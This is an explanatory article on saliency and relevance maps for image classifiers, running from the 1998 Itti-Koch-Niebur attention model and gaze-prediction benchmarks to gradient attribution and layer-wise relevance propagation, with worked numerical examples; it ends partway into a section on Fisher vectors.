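# Saliency and relevance maps for explaining image classifiers, from classical vision to gradient methods

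## What a pixel map can say about a classifier's decision

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it matters, usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. In the study of vision, the map shows which parts of a scene draw the eye. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers began using the same name for maps that show which parts of an image matter to the label a classifier gives it. These are also often called relevance maps, attribution maps or sensitivity maps.

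People want pixel maps because an image classifier returns a label and a confidence level but no reasons. A developer may want to know whether the label "boat" depends on the hull or the water around it, and a doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Both are asking which pixels matter, but a pixel can matter because it stands out, because changing it would change the score, or because it contributed part of the score. A small example is enough to show that these three senses can apply to different pixels.

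### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one brightness per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes all these numbers and returns a class score for each class. A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the score from before that step. This has a practical advantage, because the probability of "boat" also rises when the score for "car" falls, while the class score for "boat" does not depend on the other scores. An attribution method is any procedure that explains a given model's output by assigning values to its inputs.

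The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and may add a constant called the bias. Researchers devised most of the methods for neural networks on convolutional networks, which consist of many layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps, and this repeats up to the class scores. Between these layers, a function called the ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear step, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear classifier.

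The gradient of a class score gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes by a tiny amount. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. For a network, the backpropagation algorithm computes it by working from the score back to the pixels. At each linear step, it multiplies by the weights and adds up what arrives from different units. At each ReLU, it passes the derivative on if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the ReLU inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the derivatives arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so only the 0.4 is passed on. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), computing the gradient takes one or a few passes through the network, whereas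 altering the inputs one by one takes at least as many runs as there are inputs.

### Four pixels and three maps

If a four-pixel image has brightness values (3, 1, 0, 5) and a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 4, 0) and no bias, the class score is 6 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 5.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast (distance from the mean of the other three) | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | **3.67** |
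| Sensitivity (size of the weight) | 2 | 1 | **4** | 0 |
| Contribution (weight times brightness) | **6** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 4 has the highest contrast. Contrast is the crudest measure of bottom-up saliency, which is how much a location stands out from its surroundings. The centre-surround models of classical vision refine the same comparison. The calculation uses only the image, so the map would be the same for any classifier. In this example, pixel 4 has weight zero, so it cannot affect the score.

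Pixel 3 has the highest sensitivity. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the score from 5 to 9, more than the same step would at any other pixel. Yet pixel 3 is black and contributes nothing to the current score of 5. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction for a picture of a car. Sensitivity shows which changes would make the picture look more or less like a car to the classifier, but it leaves open the more basic question of why the classifier sees a car in it at all. A common version of sensitivity squares the gradient, which gives (4, 1, 16, 0) here. These values add up to 21, which measures how steep the function is at this image and has no fixed relation to the score of 5.

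Pixel 1 has the largest contribution, 6, while pixel 2 has a contribution of −1. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) make the same comparison for linear classifiers in general. They argue that a feature should count as relevant if it is present and the classifier reacts to it, and that only the product of weight and value takes both into account.

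Sensitivity and evidence also differ in photographs. Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on stretches of empty street in an image that a network labelled "scooter". The street is not evidence of a scooter, but painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an image of a partly hidden rooster, where sensitivity is high on the pixels that cover the bird because changing them could uncover more of it.

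Which quantity is appropriate depends on the question. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The multipliers show that the next dollar would earn more in the second. But if someone invested 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first. A reader who mistakes one quantity for the other will misread the map. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression test in which plain gradient methods gave a variable with a linear effect a relevance of about one, regardless of its value in the case being explained. The paper concludes that these methods are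 unsuitable for individual effects.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a map of contributions, which accounts for the score the model gave, as a guide to what would change that score. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of a linear model in which two inputs contribute +1 each, the first as 1 × 1 and the second as (−1) × (−1). Increasing both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, because their weights are equal and opposite.

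The vocabulary is inconsistent across papers. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global", while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights of a linear model a global attribution and the products of weight and input value a local one. "Saliency" can mean contrast in the image, the gradient of a class score or, in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the input value.

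### Completeness and the choice of baseline

The contributions in the example, (6, −1, 0, 0), add up to the class score. A map has this property, called completeness, when its pixel values sum to the class score or to the difference between that score and the score of a baseline. Other authors call it summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy. When it holds from each layer of a network to the next, it is usually called conservation.

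A baseline is the reference image, or replacement value, that stands for missing information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using one by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Multiplying weight by brightness implicitly uses a black image, four zeros, as the baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the general form for a linear model, in which a pixel's contribution is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the reference value.

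Suppose the baseline is a uniform grey image (1, 1, 1, 1) instead. Its score is also 5, so the difference to explain is zero, and the contributions become (4, 0, −4, 0). Pixel 3, which contributed nothing before, now counts heavily against the class because it is darker than the grey. Both lists are complete, and each is correct for its own comparison. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that with a black baseline, a black pixel can never receive any attribution because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the object is a black camera. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is near zero, unlike the grey image here, so that the attributions can be read as a division of the score itself.

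Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total. Giving each of the four pixels 1.25 also adds up to 5. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of uniform map as a warning, because it satisfies several of the formal requirements that researchers have proposed for attribution methods and is still useless.

### What changes in a deep network

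With four pixels and four weights, anyone can check what each map shows, but in a deep network no pixel has a fixed weight. Each pixel feeds several units in the first layer, each of those feeds more units in the next, and the pixel influences the class score along a very large number of paths. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over these paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinear steps. The slope of a ReLU is one where its input is positive and zero where it is negative, so a path contributes only if every ReLU along it has a positive input, which depends on the whole image.

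Adding a single ReLU after the sum in the four-pixel classifier shows the effect. For the image (3, 1, 0, 5), the sum is 5, so the ReLU leaves the score and the sensitivities unchanged. Setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the sum to −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and all four derivatives become zero. Pixel 3 therefore loses its sensitivity even though its brightness has not changed. The zero derivatives hold only for very small steps, since raising pixel 3 from 0 to 1 in the new image would raise the score from 0 to 3.

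As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows that in a ReLU network without biases, the products of gradient and pixel value add up exactly to the class score. With biases, the sum no longer equals the score, because part of the score comes from the biases and can't be assigned to any pixel.

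Interactions between pixels are a deeper problem, because one number per pixel is too little to record what pixels do in combination. Suppose the score is the product of two pixels, each with value 1. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, although the score is only 1. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the image. With the baseline (0, 0), each pixel receives one half of the credit, but with (1, 0), the second pixel receives all of it. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same answer.

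A heatmap alone does not show whether it measures contrast, sensitivity or contribution. All three may trace the outline of the same animal, for largely unrelated reasons. Outlines have high contrast, filters in early layers often respond to edges, and a method that multiplies by pixel value copies some of the photograph into the map. Ancona and colleagues note that this multiplication often makes maps sharper, and that it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original picture.

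### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart in work on language models, and the distinction applies equally to images. If pixel 4 in the example were the bright object in the middle of the scene, the contrast map would be the most plausible of the three, even though it marks the one pixel that has no effect.

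Viewers cannot tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. Viewers can compare the map with their own idea of how to recognise the object, but Ancona and colleagues warn that this favours methods that meet expectations over methods that may be closer to the network's behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues show a map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly that also marks the leaf the insect sits on. The map would look the same whether the network uses the leaf or the method marked it in error.

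*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives clear evidence against judging saliency maps by eye. It compared the maps that common methods produced for Inception v3, a large image classifier of the time, with the output of an edge detector, a simple routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output was strikingly similar to some of the maps and could also highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class. We would therefore expect a neat outline of a bird both from a faithful method and from a routine that has no access to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the caution for a newer family of image networks.

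An explanation's usefulness also doesn't prove that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. The danger is greater when someone relies on the explanation itself, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of what produced it.

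*Saliency Maps* gives an example in which two methods disagree about why a network correctly labels a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl". One map marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while the other marks an egg and the upper part of the bowl. A person looking at them has little basis for choosing, because either can be given a sensible explanation and there is no true map to compare them with. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, for instance by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how the network's score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes all such measures as proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will pass every test, since any explanation simpler than the model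 leaves something out. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

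## Saliency computed from the image alone

The contrast map in the four-pixel example is a crude version of an idea from the psychology of attention. People can't examine a whole scene in detail at once, so something must determine where they look first. Psychologists and neuroscientists proposed that the visual system compares each location with its surroundings, and computer scientists wrote programs that do the same.

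### From visual search to the saliency map

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) argued that the visual system registers simple features, such as colour, orientation and brightness, automatically and across the whole field of view at once. Recognising a combination of features takes focused attention, which moves from one location to the next.

They tested this by timing people who searched for a letter among up to 30 coloured letters. The other letters were brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was blue or an S, and so had a feature no other letter had, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search time. When people searched for a green T, which shares its shape with half the other letters and its colour with the other half, each additional letter added about 29 milliseconds if the display contained a green T and 67 milliseconds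 if it did not. The second figure is roughly twice the first, as expected if people check the letters one by one and stop when they find the target, on average halfway through.

Difficulty alone does not explain the letter-by-letter pattern in the search for the green T. Treisman and Gelade tested this by having people look for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. That search was slower overall, but the time did not increase linearly with the number of ellipses.

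In *Selecting one Among the Many*, Koch and Ullman (1984) proposed a mechanism that could steer attention in this way. They published it in a journal the following year as *Shifts in selective visual attention*. Itti and Koch (2001) called it the first explicit and neurally plausible architecture for controlling visual attention. Each elementary feature has its own map of the visual field, in which nearby locations inhibit one another, so a red blob is less conspicuous among other red blobs than among green ones. Another map, which Koch and Ullman named the saliency map, combines the feature maps into one measure of conspicuity per location.

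A "winner-take-all" network then finds the highest value in the saliency map, as in a knockout tournament. With a million locations compared in groups of ten, it needs at most 12 steps. The winner's value then decays, and attention shifts to the next most conspicuous location. Niebur and Koch write in *Control of Selective Visual Attention* that the map encodes where salient objects are but not what they are.

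### The 1998 model step by step

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) implements the idea as a complete program for colour photographs. The program has no training phase and uses the same parameters for every image.

**Image pyramid.** The program repeatedly blurs the image and halves its width and height, which gives nine scales. Scale 0 is the original and scale 8 is 256 times smaller in each direction. A pixel at scale 4 summarises a region about 16 original pixels wide.

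**Channels.** With r, g and b for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, the intensity is I = (r + g + b)/3. For colour, the program first divides r, g and b by I to separate hue from brightness. It sets them to zero wherever I is no more than a tenth of its maximum in the image, because people can't perceive differences in hue in very dark areas. It then computes four colour channels and replaces negative values with zero:

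- R = r − (g + b)/2
- G = g − (r + b)/2
- B = b − (r + g)/2
- Y = (r + g)/2 − |r − g|/2 − b

A grey pixel, with r = g = b, has the value zero in all four colour channels. To detect orientation, the program applies Gabor filters at four angles θ (0°, 45°, 90° and 135°). These filters are small striped patterns that respond to bars and edges at a particular angle.

**Centre-surround differences.** The program compares a pixel at a fine scale c, the centre, with the corresponding pixel at a coarser scale s, the surround. It uses c = 2, 3 and 4, each with s = c + 3 and s = c + 4, so there are six pairs of scales. The symbol ⊖ means enlarging the coarser map to the size of the finer one and subtracting pixel by pixel:

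- Intensity: I(c, s) = |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|
- Red and green: RG(c, s) = |(R(c) − G(c)) ⊖ (G(s) − R(s))|
- Blue and yellow: BY(c, s) = |(B(c) − Y(c)) ⊖ (Y(s) − B(s))|
- Orientation: O(c, s, θ) = |O(c, θ) ⊖ O(s, θ)|

The two colour formulas are as printed in 1998, and they seem to contain a sign error. Suppose R − G is 1 for red and −1 for green. The red–green formula then gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a red spot on a green background and 1 − (−1) = 2 for a uniform red area, the reverse of what Itti and colleagues describe. Using R(s) − G(s) for the surround gives 2 for the spot and 0 for the uniform area.

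To see what the intensity formula measures, suppose a patch of 4 × 4 pixels has brightness 20 everywhere except in one 2 × 2 corner block, where it is 100. For simplicity, we can replace the blurring with plain averages, using the corner block as the centre and the whole patch as the surround.

| Patch | Centre | Surround | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright block (100) on dark (20) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
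| Dark block (20) on bright (100) | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Uniformly bright (100) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Brightness alone does not make a region salient. A uniformly bright patch scores zero, and a dark block on a bright background scores as high as a bright block on a dark one.

Six pairs of scales give 6 intensity maps, 12 colour maps (two colour pairs) and 24 orientation maps (four angles), 42 in total. These are much like the feature maps in a convolutional network, except that people designed the filters by hand.

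**Normalisation.** Niebur and Koch had added their feature maps with fixed weights. With 42 maps, an object that stands out strongly in only one or two of them could be masked by weak responses in the rest. Itti and colleagues introduced an operator, N, which rescales each map to a common range from 0 to M, computes m̄, the average of all the local peaks except the highest, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m̄)². If M is 10, the factor is 64 when the other peaks average 2, but only 1 when they average 9. This gives a map with one strong peak much more weight than a map with many similar peaks. Lucas (2019), in *Visual Attention*, lists the operator among the model's weaknesses because it is crucial to the model but lacks a solid theoretical foundation.

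**Combined map.** The program shrinks the normalised maps to scale 4 and adds them up within each channel, which gives one "conspicuity map" each for intensity (Ī), colour (C̄) and orientation (Ō). For orientation, it adds up the maps for each angle and normalises each sum before combining the four. The saliency map is

S = [N(Ī) + N(C̄) + N(Ō)] / 3.

For a 640 × 480-pixel photograph, S has only 40 × 30 values. Itti and colleagues keep the channels separate until the end because they assume that similar features compete with each other, while colour, intensity and orientation contribute independently.

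**Selection and inhibition of return.** A winner-take-all network picks the location with the highest saliency, and attention covers a disc around it with a radius of one-sixth of the image's shorter side. The program then suppresses that area for about 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time so that attention doesn't return to it at once. In one street scene, attention goes first to an orange telephone box, which stands out strongly in the colour map.

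The model reproduced the pattern from the search experiments. It always attended first to a target with a unique colour, orientation, intensity or size, however many distractors there were. When a combination of features defined the target, search time increased linearly with the number of distractors. In photographs, most of the locations it selected were objects of interest such as faces, flags and vehicles, but Itti and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective reference for judging this. Lucas points out that the paper contains no comparison with eye-tracking data and that the model assigns saliency to points rather than objects. Only features with their own maps can make something salient, so the model misses motion, for example.

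### From contrast to learned gaze prediction

Later methods replaced the 1998 formulas with other definitions of what stands out. The spectral residual method, from 2007, uses the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of wave patterns. It takes the logarithm of the waves' amplitudes, subtracts a smoothed copy of the result, and converts what remains back into an image. Regular patterns largely cancel out, leaving irregular places bright.

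Graph-based visual saliency starts from low-level features similar to those of the 1998 model but, according to *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026), builds a graph over them and uses Markov chains, which are random walks with fixed transition probabilities. The walk is more likely to move between locations that are close together and look different, so it spends most of its time at locations unlike their surroundings. A location's saliency is the share of time the walk spends there.

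Salient object detection produces a mask that covers the whole of the most prominent object, and researchers score it by its overlap with masks that people have drawn. In a photograph of a person, the mask should cover the whole person, including the shoes, while a gaze map might peak at the eyes.

The largest change came when researchers began to train networks on recorded gaze. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) write in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* that early models relied on contrast and edges, that later ones added more and more semantic features, and that "saliency" in computer vision now means whatever predicts where people look. Since DeepGaze I, all high-performing models have reused features that a network learned on another vision task.

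*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) describes one of its successors, DeepGaze IIE. The model passes the image through several networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keeps their weights frozen. A small "readout" network, trained on human fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), turns the pretrained networks' internal activations into a map. The model combines this map with a centre bias, people's tendency to look near the middle of a picture, and outputs a probability for each location.

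### Scoring a map against recorded gaze

The standard benchmark is the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* of Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues. Its MIT300 dataset contains 300 indoor and outdoor scenes, each viewed freely for three seconds, with 39 observers in total. The observers' fixations remain private so that nobody can train on them.

There are several ways to compare a map with fixations. *Saliency Prediction with External Knowledge* (2020) gives these definitions for the common ones:

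- **AUC**, the area under the ROC curve, treats the map as a classifier that separates fixated pixels from others. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.
- **Shuffled AUC** takes its non-fixated points from fixations on other images, so a map gains nothing by merely favouring the centre.
- **Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** rescales the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and averages its values at the fixated pixels. Chance is 0.
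- **Correlation, similarity and Kullback-Leibler divergence** compare the whole map with a smoothed map of the fixations.

Information gain is a newer measure for models that output probabilities. Kümmerer and colleagues define it as the average of log p(x) − log p₀(x) over all fixations, where p(x) is the model's probability for the fixated location x and p₀(x) is the probability from a baseline based only on the centre bias. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and one bit means that the model typically gives fixated locations twice the baseline's probability.

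*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that these measures often rank models differently. Some of the disagreement comes from scoring a map that does not suit the measure. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017), DeepGaze II has an NSS of 2.49 with a map derived for NSS, but only 1.01 with a map derived for shuffled AUC. AIM, a much older model, has an NSS of 1.50 with a map derived for NSS. The benchmark now derives the best map for each measure from a model's probabilities.

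Learned models perform far better than the 1998 model on all of these measures. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025) lists their MIT300 results: the model of Itti and colleagues has an AUC of 0.54 and an NSS of 0.41, while DeepGaze IIE has an AUC of 0.88 and an NSS of 2.53. Centre bias accounts for only part of the gap, because the shuffled AUC scores are still 0.54 and 0.79. Contrast in colour, intensity and orientation is a poor predictor of where people look in photographs, at least as the 1998 model combines it.

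Current models can predict a person's fixations slightly better than other people's fixations do, as the latter is usually estimated. Averaged over five datasets, the model that Kümmerer and colleagues trained in 2025 reaches an information gain of 1.03 bits per fixation, compared with 0.995 for their "gold standard", which predicts each observer's fixations from those of others who saw the same image. But some of what a gaze model learns is specific to the experiment that produced the data. When Kümmerer and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, it lost more than 40 per cent of its information gain, and training on four other datasets still left 58 per cent of that loss. Adjusting fewer than 20 parameters, for things such as the centre bias and the spread of fixations, recovered about three-quarters of the remainder.

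Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, argue that the gold standard was too low. The usual method adds up blobs of fixed width, one at each recorded fixation. With only about 15 observers per image, this blurs tight clusters and leaves gaps elsewhere. They let the width vary with the density of fixations, mixed in a centre bias, a uniform background and the predictions of a leading saliency model, and tuned the mixture for each image. The median improvement in log-likelihood was 5 to 15 per cent, depending on the benchmark, and for the most affected images it exceeded 25 per cent. They conclude that models still have significant room to improve. The new ceiling could hardly fall below the saliency model whose predictions it includes, but the size of the gap is still informative because it reflects what other viewers' fixations on the same image add to the model's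 prediction.

### Two meanings of "gradient"

Edge detectors, whose output can resemble an explanation map, are even simpler than saliency models. A basic detector estimates the horizontal change in brightness at position (x, y) as

Gₓ = [I(x + 1, y) − I(x − 1, y)] / 2,

estimates the vertical change G_y in the same way, and takes √(Gₓ² + G_y²) as the strength of the edge. In a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, the horizontal change is 40 at the third and fourth pixels and zero at the second and fifth. Practical detectors add refinements. The Sobel filter also averages over neighbouring rows or columns to reduce noise, and the Canny detector thins the result to narrow lines.

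This is a gradient of brightness with respect to position. The gradient of a class score is a derivative with respect to brightness at a fixed position. Suppose a linear classifier with weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) receives the same row of pixels. The class gradient is 2 at the last pixel and zero at all the others, including the two beside the edge. Replacing the row with uniform grey would remove the edge without changing this gradient. In a deep network the class gradient also depends on the image, but it still measures how the score changes with brightness, rather than how brightness changes across the image. Changing a network's weights can change the class gradient but not an edge map, so researchers use edge detectors as a control when they test explanation maps.

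### What these maps leave out

Like the contrast map in the four-pixel example, none of these maps depends on a classifier or a class. A harbour photograph has the same saliency map for the labels "boat" and "sky". The map may well highlight the hull of a boat, since photographers tend to put their subject where it stands out. It would still be the wrong explanation for the output of a classifier that recognises boats by the water.

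Even a model that predicted human fixations perfectly would reveal nothing about how another system assigns labels, because the fixations come from people looking at pictures. This also applies to DeepGaze IIE, even though it is built from networks pretrained on labelled photographs. Its readout is trained to match human gaze, and that training doesn't use the label that any of those networks would give the image.

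The scoring methods, however, can be applied to any map. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses AUC, NSS and information gain to score explanations of classifiers, replacing the fixations with a thresholded reference map. The meaning of the score depends on the source of the reference map. If the map records human gaze, a high score is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

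## Relevance maps for classifiers built on local image features

A map that explains a label has to start from the class score instead of the image alone. Before deep networks replaced them, the classifiers that won image recognition competitions computed this score from descriptions of small image patches. Researchers can trace such a score back to the patches, in some cases exactly.

### From patches to a class score

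The classifier first describes many small patches of the image, usually with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT divides each patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, giving 128 numbers per patch. It uses the same spatial gradients as edge detectors, so these numbers mostly capture edges and texture.

Next, the classifier compares each description with a fixed vocabulary of visual words. Each word is a prototype of small patches, usually the centre of a cluster of similar patches from the training images. The classifier then pools the results into one vector with an entry for each word. Sum pooling counts how often a word occurs, while max pooling keeps only its strongest match. Researchers call this vector a bag of visual words because it doesn't record where in the image the words occur.

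*The Visual Extent of an Object* (Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha, 2011) describes how the field gradually stopped using location. Early methods used the spatial arrangement of regions, and later ones counted visual words at salient points. When researchers found that the number of patches mattered more than their position, they began sampling on a dense regular grid, which mixes object and background indiscriminately.

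Finally, a support vector machine (SVM) turns the vector x into a class score by comparing it with selected training images, the support vectors:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Here xᵢ is the vector of a support image, yᵢ is +1 if that image shows the class and −1 otherwise, αᵢ is a learned positive weight, and b is the bias. The kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. A positive score means the class is present. The simplest kernel multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, which makes the SVM a linear classifier with one weight per visual word.

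Dalal and Triggs had already visualized what a linear classifier uses when they introduced HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) for pedestrian detection in 2005. HOG also records edge directions cell by cell, but its cells form a fixed grid, so each learned weight belongs to a known place in the detection window. Dalal and Triggs displayed the weights at those places and found that the detector relied mainly on a person's outline, especially the head, shoulders and feet. They also displayed a test image's features multiplied by the weights, which shows how much each feature contributes to the score rather than how sensitive the score is to it. In a bag of visual words, a weight applies to every patch assigned to its word, wherever the patch is in the image, so making a map requires tracing the weights back to the patches.

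### The first maps

Uijlings and colleagues mention a 2007 pixel map by Tuytelaars and Schmid that estimated how likely each visual word was to belong to an object. The map treated the words as independent and did not divide up a classifier's score for the whole image.

Liu and Wang (2012), in *What has my classifier learned?*, defined a set of small, non-overlapping regions such that removing any one of them makes the classifier wrong. The set can reveal biases in a collection of images, and users can improve a classifier by removing inappropriate regions. But it does not divide the classifier's score among the regions, and it misses duplicated evidence. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", removing one doesn't change the label, so neither wheel belongs to the set.

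Uijlings and colleagues divided the score itself. They used the histogram intersection kernel, which measures the overlap between two lists of word counts:

k(x, z) = Σ_d min(x_d, z_d)

Because this kernel is a sum over visual words, the score is too. Suppose an image contains word 1 three times and word 2 once, so x = (3, 1). The two support images, both with α = 1, are a positive one with counts (4, 0) and a negative one with counts (1, 2). Word 1 contributes min(3, 4) − min(3, 1) = 2, and word 2 contributes min(1, 0) − min(1, 2) = −1, so the score without the bias is 1. Uijlings and colleagues then divide each word's contribution evenly among its patches, so the three patches of word 1 get 2/3 each and the patch of word 2 gets −1. The patch contributions add up to exactly the score minus the bias, which isn't assigned to any word.

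They tested their classifier on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of Flickr photographs with 20 classes. The usual measure is mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier more consistently ranks images with an object above those without it. With the kernel needed for exact maps, the classifier scored 0.57 on the 2007 images, the same as with the more common χ² kernel.

Their maps showed that the classifier recognised boats by their surroundings. Water and sky were positive overall, and the horizon was consistently positive. Ropes and masts were also positive, but the hulls were so negative that the boat as a whole counted against the label "boat". This resulted from how the classifier had learned, since patches on boats do contain useful information. When Uijlings and colleagues used the known object locations to train on boats and their surroundings separately, the boats were at least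 as informative as the surroundings.

The maps were also fragmented, with positive and negative contributions alternating over small details and never covering a whole object. Individual visual words were less specific to objects than people had assumed. Fewer than 2 per cent of them fell on an object in more than 75 per cent of their occurrences.

### Tracing the score back in three steps

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this approach to other kernels, vocabularies and kinds of pooling. Their method works backward through the classifier's stages and divides the relevance at each stage among that stage's inputs. They also applied this idea to neural networks.

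**From the score to the vector entries.** If the kernel is a sum over entries, the relevance of entry d is

R_d = b/V + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k_d(xᵢ,d, x_d),

where k_d is the part of the kernel that compares entry d and V is the number of entries. Each entry gets an equal share of the bias, so the relevances add up exactly to the score. Other kernels, such as the χ² kernel, need an approximation. Bach and colleagues look for a nearby vector x₀ with a score of zero, which acts as a baseline, and multiply the gradient at x₀ by the difference between x and x₀. The relevances then add up only approximately to the score.

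**From the entries to the patches.** If m_d(l) is the amount that patch l added to entry d, the patch receives

R_l = Σ_d R_d · m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′).

When no patch added anything to an entry, all patches share its relevance equally. Such an entry can still matter because some kernels also depend on words that are missing from this image but present in a support image.

The method divides each patch's relevance equally among the pixels the patch covers. A pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the patches that cover it.

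For example, take a linear classifier with weights (1.5, −0.5) and no bias, and an image with two patches of word 1 and one patch of word 2. The vector is (2, 1), and the score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The first step gives word 1 a relevance of 3 and word 2 a relevance of −0.5. If each patch covers four pixels, the other two steps give:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
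| Relevance of the patch | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Relevance per pixel | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The patch relevances add up to 2.5. If patches B and C overlap, each shared pixel gets 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25, and the total stays the same.

Patches A and B receive equal relevance even if A shows a wheel and B shows a round cloud. This is correct for this classifier, because its vector contains only how many times each word occurs. With max pooling, the patch that matches word 1 better would receive all of that word's relevance.

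Bach and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier trained to detect polygons in images that could also contain circles. The training labels did not include the shapes' positions, yet in a larger test image the polygons received positive relevance, the circles weakly negative, and the empty areas close to zero. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the maps for "cat" marked fur, but also wood and plaster with a similar texture. Blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane", while the planes' tails consistently received negative relevance.

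The way a map is displayed can affect how it is read. Bach and colleagues divide each map's values by its largest absolute value, so weak evidence can look as vivid as strong evidence. If the class is absent, a few unimportant patches may dominate the picture. Bach and colleagues suggest using one scale for a whole set of images to avoid this.

### Fisher vectors and the problem of cancelling patches

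A word count discards how well each patch fits its word, while Fisher vectors keep more of this information. Their vocabulary is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, each describing a cluster of similar patches. For each Gaussian, the vector records how strongly the image's patches belong to it, how far they lie from its mean, and how their spread differs from its variance. With 80 numbers per patch, the vector has 1 + 2 × 80 = 161 entries per Gaussian instead of one count per word.

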